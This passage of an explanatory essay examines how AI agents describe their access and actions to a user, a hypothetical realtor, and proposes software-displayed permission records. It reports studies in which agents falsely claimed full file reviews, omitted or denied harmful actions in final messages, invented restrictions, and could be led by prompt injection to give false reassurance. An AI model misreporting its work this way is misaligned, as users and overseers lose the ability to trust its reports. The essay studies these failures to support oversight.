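Chu didn't test what agents tell users. But an agent describing its access from memory would rely on notes like these, and an invented restriction would then do more harm than a false authorisation. In the experiment, an invented restriction did little damage because it mostly led to unnecessary questions. If the assistant told Ruth that it needed approval to open old client files when it didn't, though, she would think those files were protected. She would be more likely to notice a false authorisation, because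 she might remember that she never gave it.

Changing one sentence in the agents' standing instructions did help. Chu replaced the vague "Some actions need approval" with a statement that only the rules or the user's request could create such a requirement. On the reserved tasks, the share of summaries with invented restrictions fell from 1.8 to 0.3 per cent. Agents still asked for the approvals they needed about as often as before.

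### What an agent reports having done

Ruth might also ask which messages the assistant opened. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) checked similar reports against the record. They asked agents based on twelve models to review sets of files and explain how they had done it. The agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9 per cent of runs. In the final reports from 80.4 per cent of those runs, the agents either falsely claimed a full review or didn't mention the unopened files.

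These agents exaggerated how much they had read, whereas Ruth would worry about an assistant that had read more than it admitted. Evidence on harmful actions is closer to her concern. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) recreated reported incidents with current models. Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions, and GPT-5.6-luna's did so in 18 of 49. The researchers selected tasks likely to go wrong, so these figures apply to the occasions when Ruth would most need a true answer, not to ordinary showings.

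An agent may also misjudge who can see what it writes. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) didn't reliably track who could see which channels. Ruth therefore couldn't rely on her assistant's assurance that only she would see a message, just as she couldn't rely on the reasons it gave for acting, such as Claude's statement that it had inferred permission.

### What software can read from the token

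The assistant's software can determine what Ruth granted without involving the model. When Google issues the tokens, its response lists the scopes she approved, which may be fewer than the developer requested if she left a box unticked. The software can save that list and show it to her later.

An agent's saved list of its permissions can become outdated, for instance if the user removes access at Google. Software can check whether an OAuth token is still active by sending it to the account provider. This method is called token introspection, and the Internet Engineering Task Force published it as a standard, RFC 7662, in 2015. The provider's reply must state whether the token is active, and may also include its scopes, account and expiry time. The standard is mainly meant for services that receive tokens and need to check them, so the maker of an assistant can't assume that every provider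 will answer its requests. Google has a similar service.

Even a complete answer would leave out much of what Ruth needs to know:

- It lists operations the account provider will accept, not the tools in the connector.
- It omits the product's settings, including whether the assistant must ask before it sends.
- Its expiry time may be that of the access token, not of the lasting access that Ruth granted.
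- It contains nothing about the 240 households in her mailbox, the copies in saved chats, or another route into the account, such as a browser where she is already signed in.

It also leaves out the task. Surapani and colleagues want people to be able to trace every consequential action to a person, confirm that it stayed within what that person delegated, and contest it afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably allow all three. The token's record helps with tracing, but nobody could use it to confirm that Ruth had delegated only the showings.

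Nelson (2026), in *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization*, proposes a signed receipt that would fill this gap. The company behind the agent would show Ruth its instructions to the agent, the permitted and forbidden actions, and a start and end date. Before the agent could begin, she would sign them with a private cryptographic key, and a public log that nobody can alter undetected would record the time. The receipt could also include a fingerprint of the agent's tools, so that the check would fail if the tools later changed, for example if a connector gained the ability to send.

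This is a draft by one person, whose company, Authproof, offers a hosted service based on it. It is not a standard, and the May version expired on 22 November. The rules in a receipt can't contain ordinary language, so Ruth would read a plain-language summary and sign a technical notation, and somebody would still have to check that the two matched. Her signature would be stronger evidence that she had approved a particular text than a click would be, but in Faden and Beauchamp's terms it would still be evidence only of effective consent.

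### Whether a true explanation would help

Even accurate explanations can lead people to agree too readily. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), 1,626 people judged product reviews or answered law-school admission questions with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong. On beer reviews, people were 89 per cent accurate when the AI showed only its recommendation and its confidence, and 88 per cent when it also highlighted the words behind its answer.

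The result may not fully carry over to access statements, because those explanations gave reasons for an answer, while an access statement describes a permission. But an assistant that explains why it needs Ruth's mail also gives her a reason to click Allow, and its maker benefits if she does.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports conditions in which explanations do help. In five experiments with 731 people, an AI suggested which of four exits led out of a maze and sometimes highlighted its proposed path. The highlighting didn't reduce how often people accepted wrong suggestions in small and medium mazes, but it did in the largest, where following a path was much easier than finding one. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the explanation was easier to check or when a correct answer paid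 more.

Whenever the AI was wrong about the maze, its highlighted path went through a wall, so anyone who followed the path could see the error. Most statements about access can't be checked just by reading them. If Ruth reads "I can't open files from past sales", she can't tell from the sentence that it is false. She would need to compare it with something else, such as Google's own list of what the assistant can access, which is one click away.

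The display also has to be based on a reliable record. In an early session run by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a participant ordering a pizza read in the agent's log that it had added three items to the cart and believed it, although the cart held only two. Their redesigned display also relied on the agent's reasoning, so it showed a green tick if the agent wrongly concluded it had met a requirement. The researchers suspect that these ticks contributed to the false confidence described earlier. Among people who accepted a wrong answer, confidence averaged 4.82 out of 7 with the new display, compared with 3.64 with the old one.

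### Three designs for the showing scheduler

Suppose Ruth's token includes gmail.modify and permission to edit events on all her calendars. The product's settings let the assistant read without asking but require her approval before it sends. The assistant's maker could build the explanation in three ways. The statements below are invented, and italics mark words that are wrong or could become wrong.

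The model could describe its access from memory:

> "I can see *your emails about showings* and your calendar. I can draft replies, but *I can't send anything unless you approve it*. *I can't open files from past sales*, and *I only have access while you're using me*. *You can disconnect me by telling me to stop.*"

This statement is the easiest to read but the least reliable. The assistant can open all 37,500 messages, including those from past sales, and its access continues when Ruth is away. Telling it to stop wouldn't cancel the token. The sentence about sending is true today, but it presents a changeable setting as something the assistant is unable to do. A prompt injection in an email could also make the assistant falsely reassure her.

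Alternatively, the software could read the token and settings and have the model put them into words:

> "I can read all your email, including old messages, and write and send email as you. I have to ask you before I send anything. I can view and edit events on all your calendars. *I can't delete your email. My access expires in about an hour.*"

This is much better, because Ruth learns that the assistant can reach old mail. It has two errors because the record is incomplete. The assistant can still move mail to the trash, and the one-hour limit applies only to the access token. A developer could prevent both errors by adding an approved explanation of each scope to the record. But the software could then show those explanations to Ruth directly, without the risk that the model rewords them badly.

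In the third design, software outside the model displays the record in fixed wording, and the model only answers questions about it:

> "This assistant can open any message in your mailbox, including mail from past clients. It can send email as you, but your current setting requires it to ask first. It can move mail to the trash and change events on all calendars you can edit, including shared ones. Access continues until you remove it. Removing access does not delete saved chats. [Remove access] [Check with Google]"

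The panel could show an outdated setting if an administrator changed it after the panel loaded. It would also be incomplete if Ruth had given a browser agent access to the same account. The assistant's maker could word a description badly, but the mistake would appear on every customer's screen, where a regulator or a rival could find it, and the maker could correct it once for everyone. The consequence ledger that Hossain and colleagues tested follows the same principle, since it does not rely on the agent's own description of what it did.

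*AC4A* (2026) has a dashboard that can show an agent's current permissions as plain sentences and lets the user remove permissions at any time. Its log records which permission allowed or blocked each access attempt. Because the same permissions control what the agent can reach, the display is less likely to diverge from what the software enforces.

The model would still be useful beside the panel. Ruth could ask whether the assistant can open the 2021 inspection report, and if it wrongly answered no, the panel on the same screen would show the words "any message in your mailbox". That should make the error easy to notice, though nobody has yet tested whether users like her would.

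The maker would also have to decide how often to show the panel. If it appeared before each of Ruth's 40 monthly showing requests, she would see nearly identical text 480 times a year and probably stop reading it. It could instead appear when she connects the account, when a tool or setting changes, and when the assistant first opens mail from a client whose sale has closed.

Ruth and Luis could also show fixed wording to their clients. Luis could copy it into the one-page form he gives Mrs Hall, so she would learn that the agent can open any email she has sent him, including the one with her alarm code.
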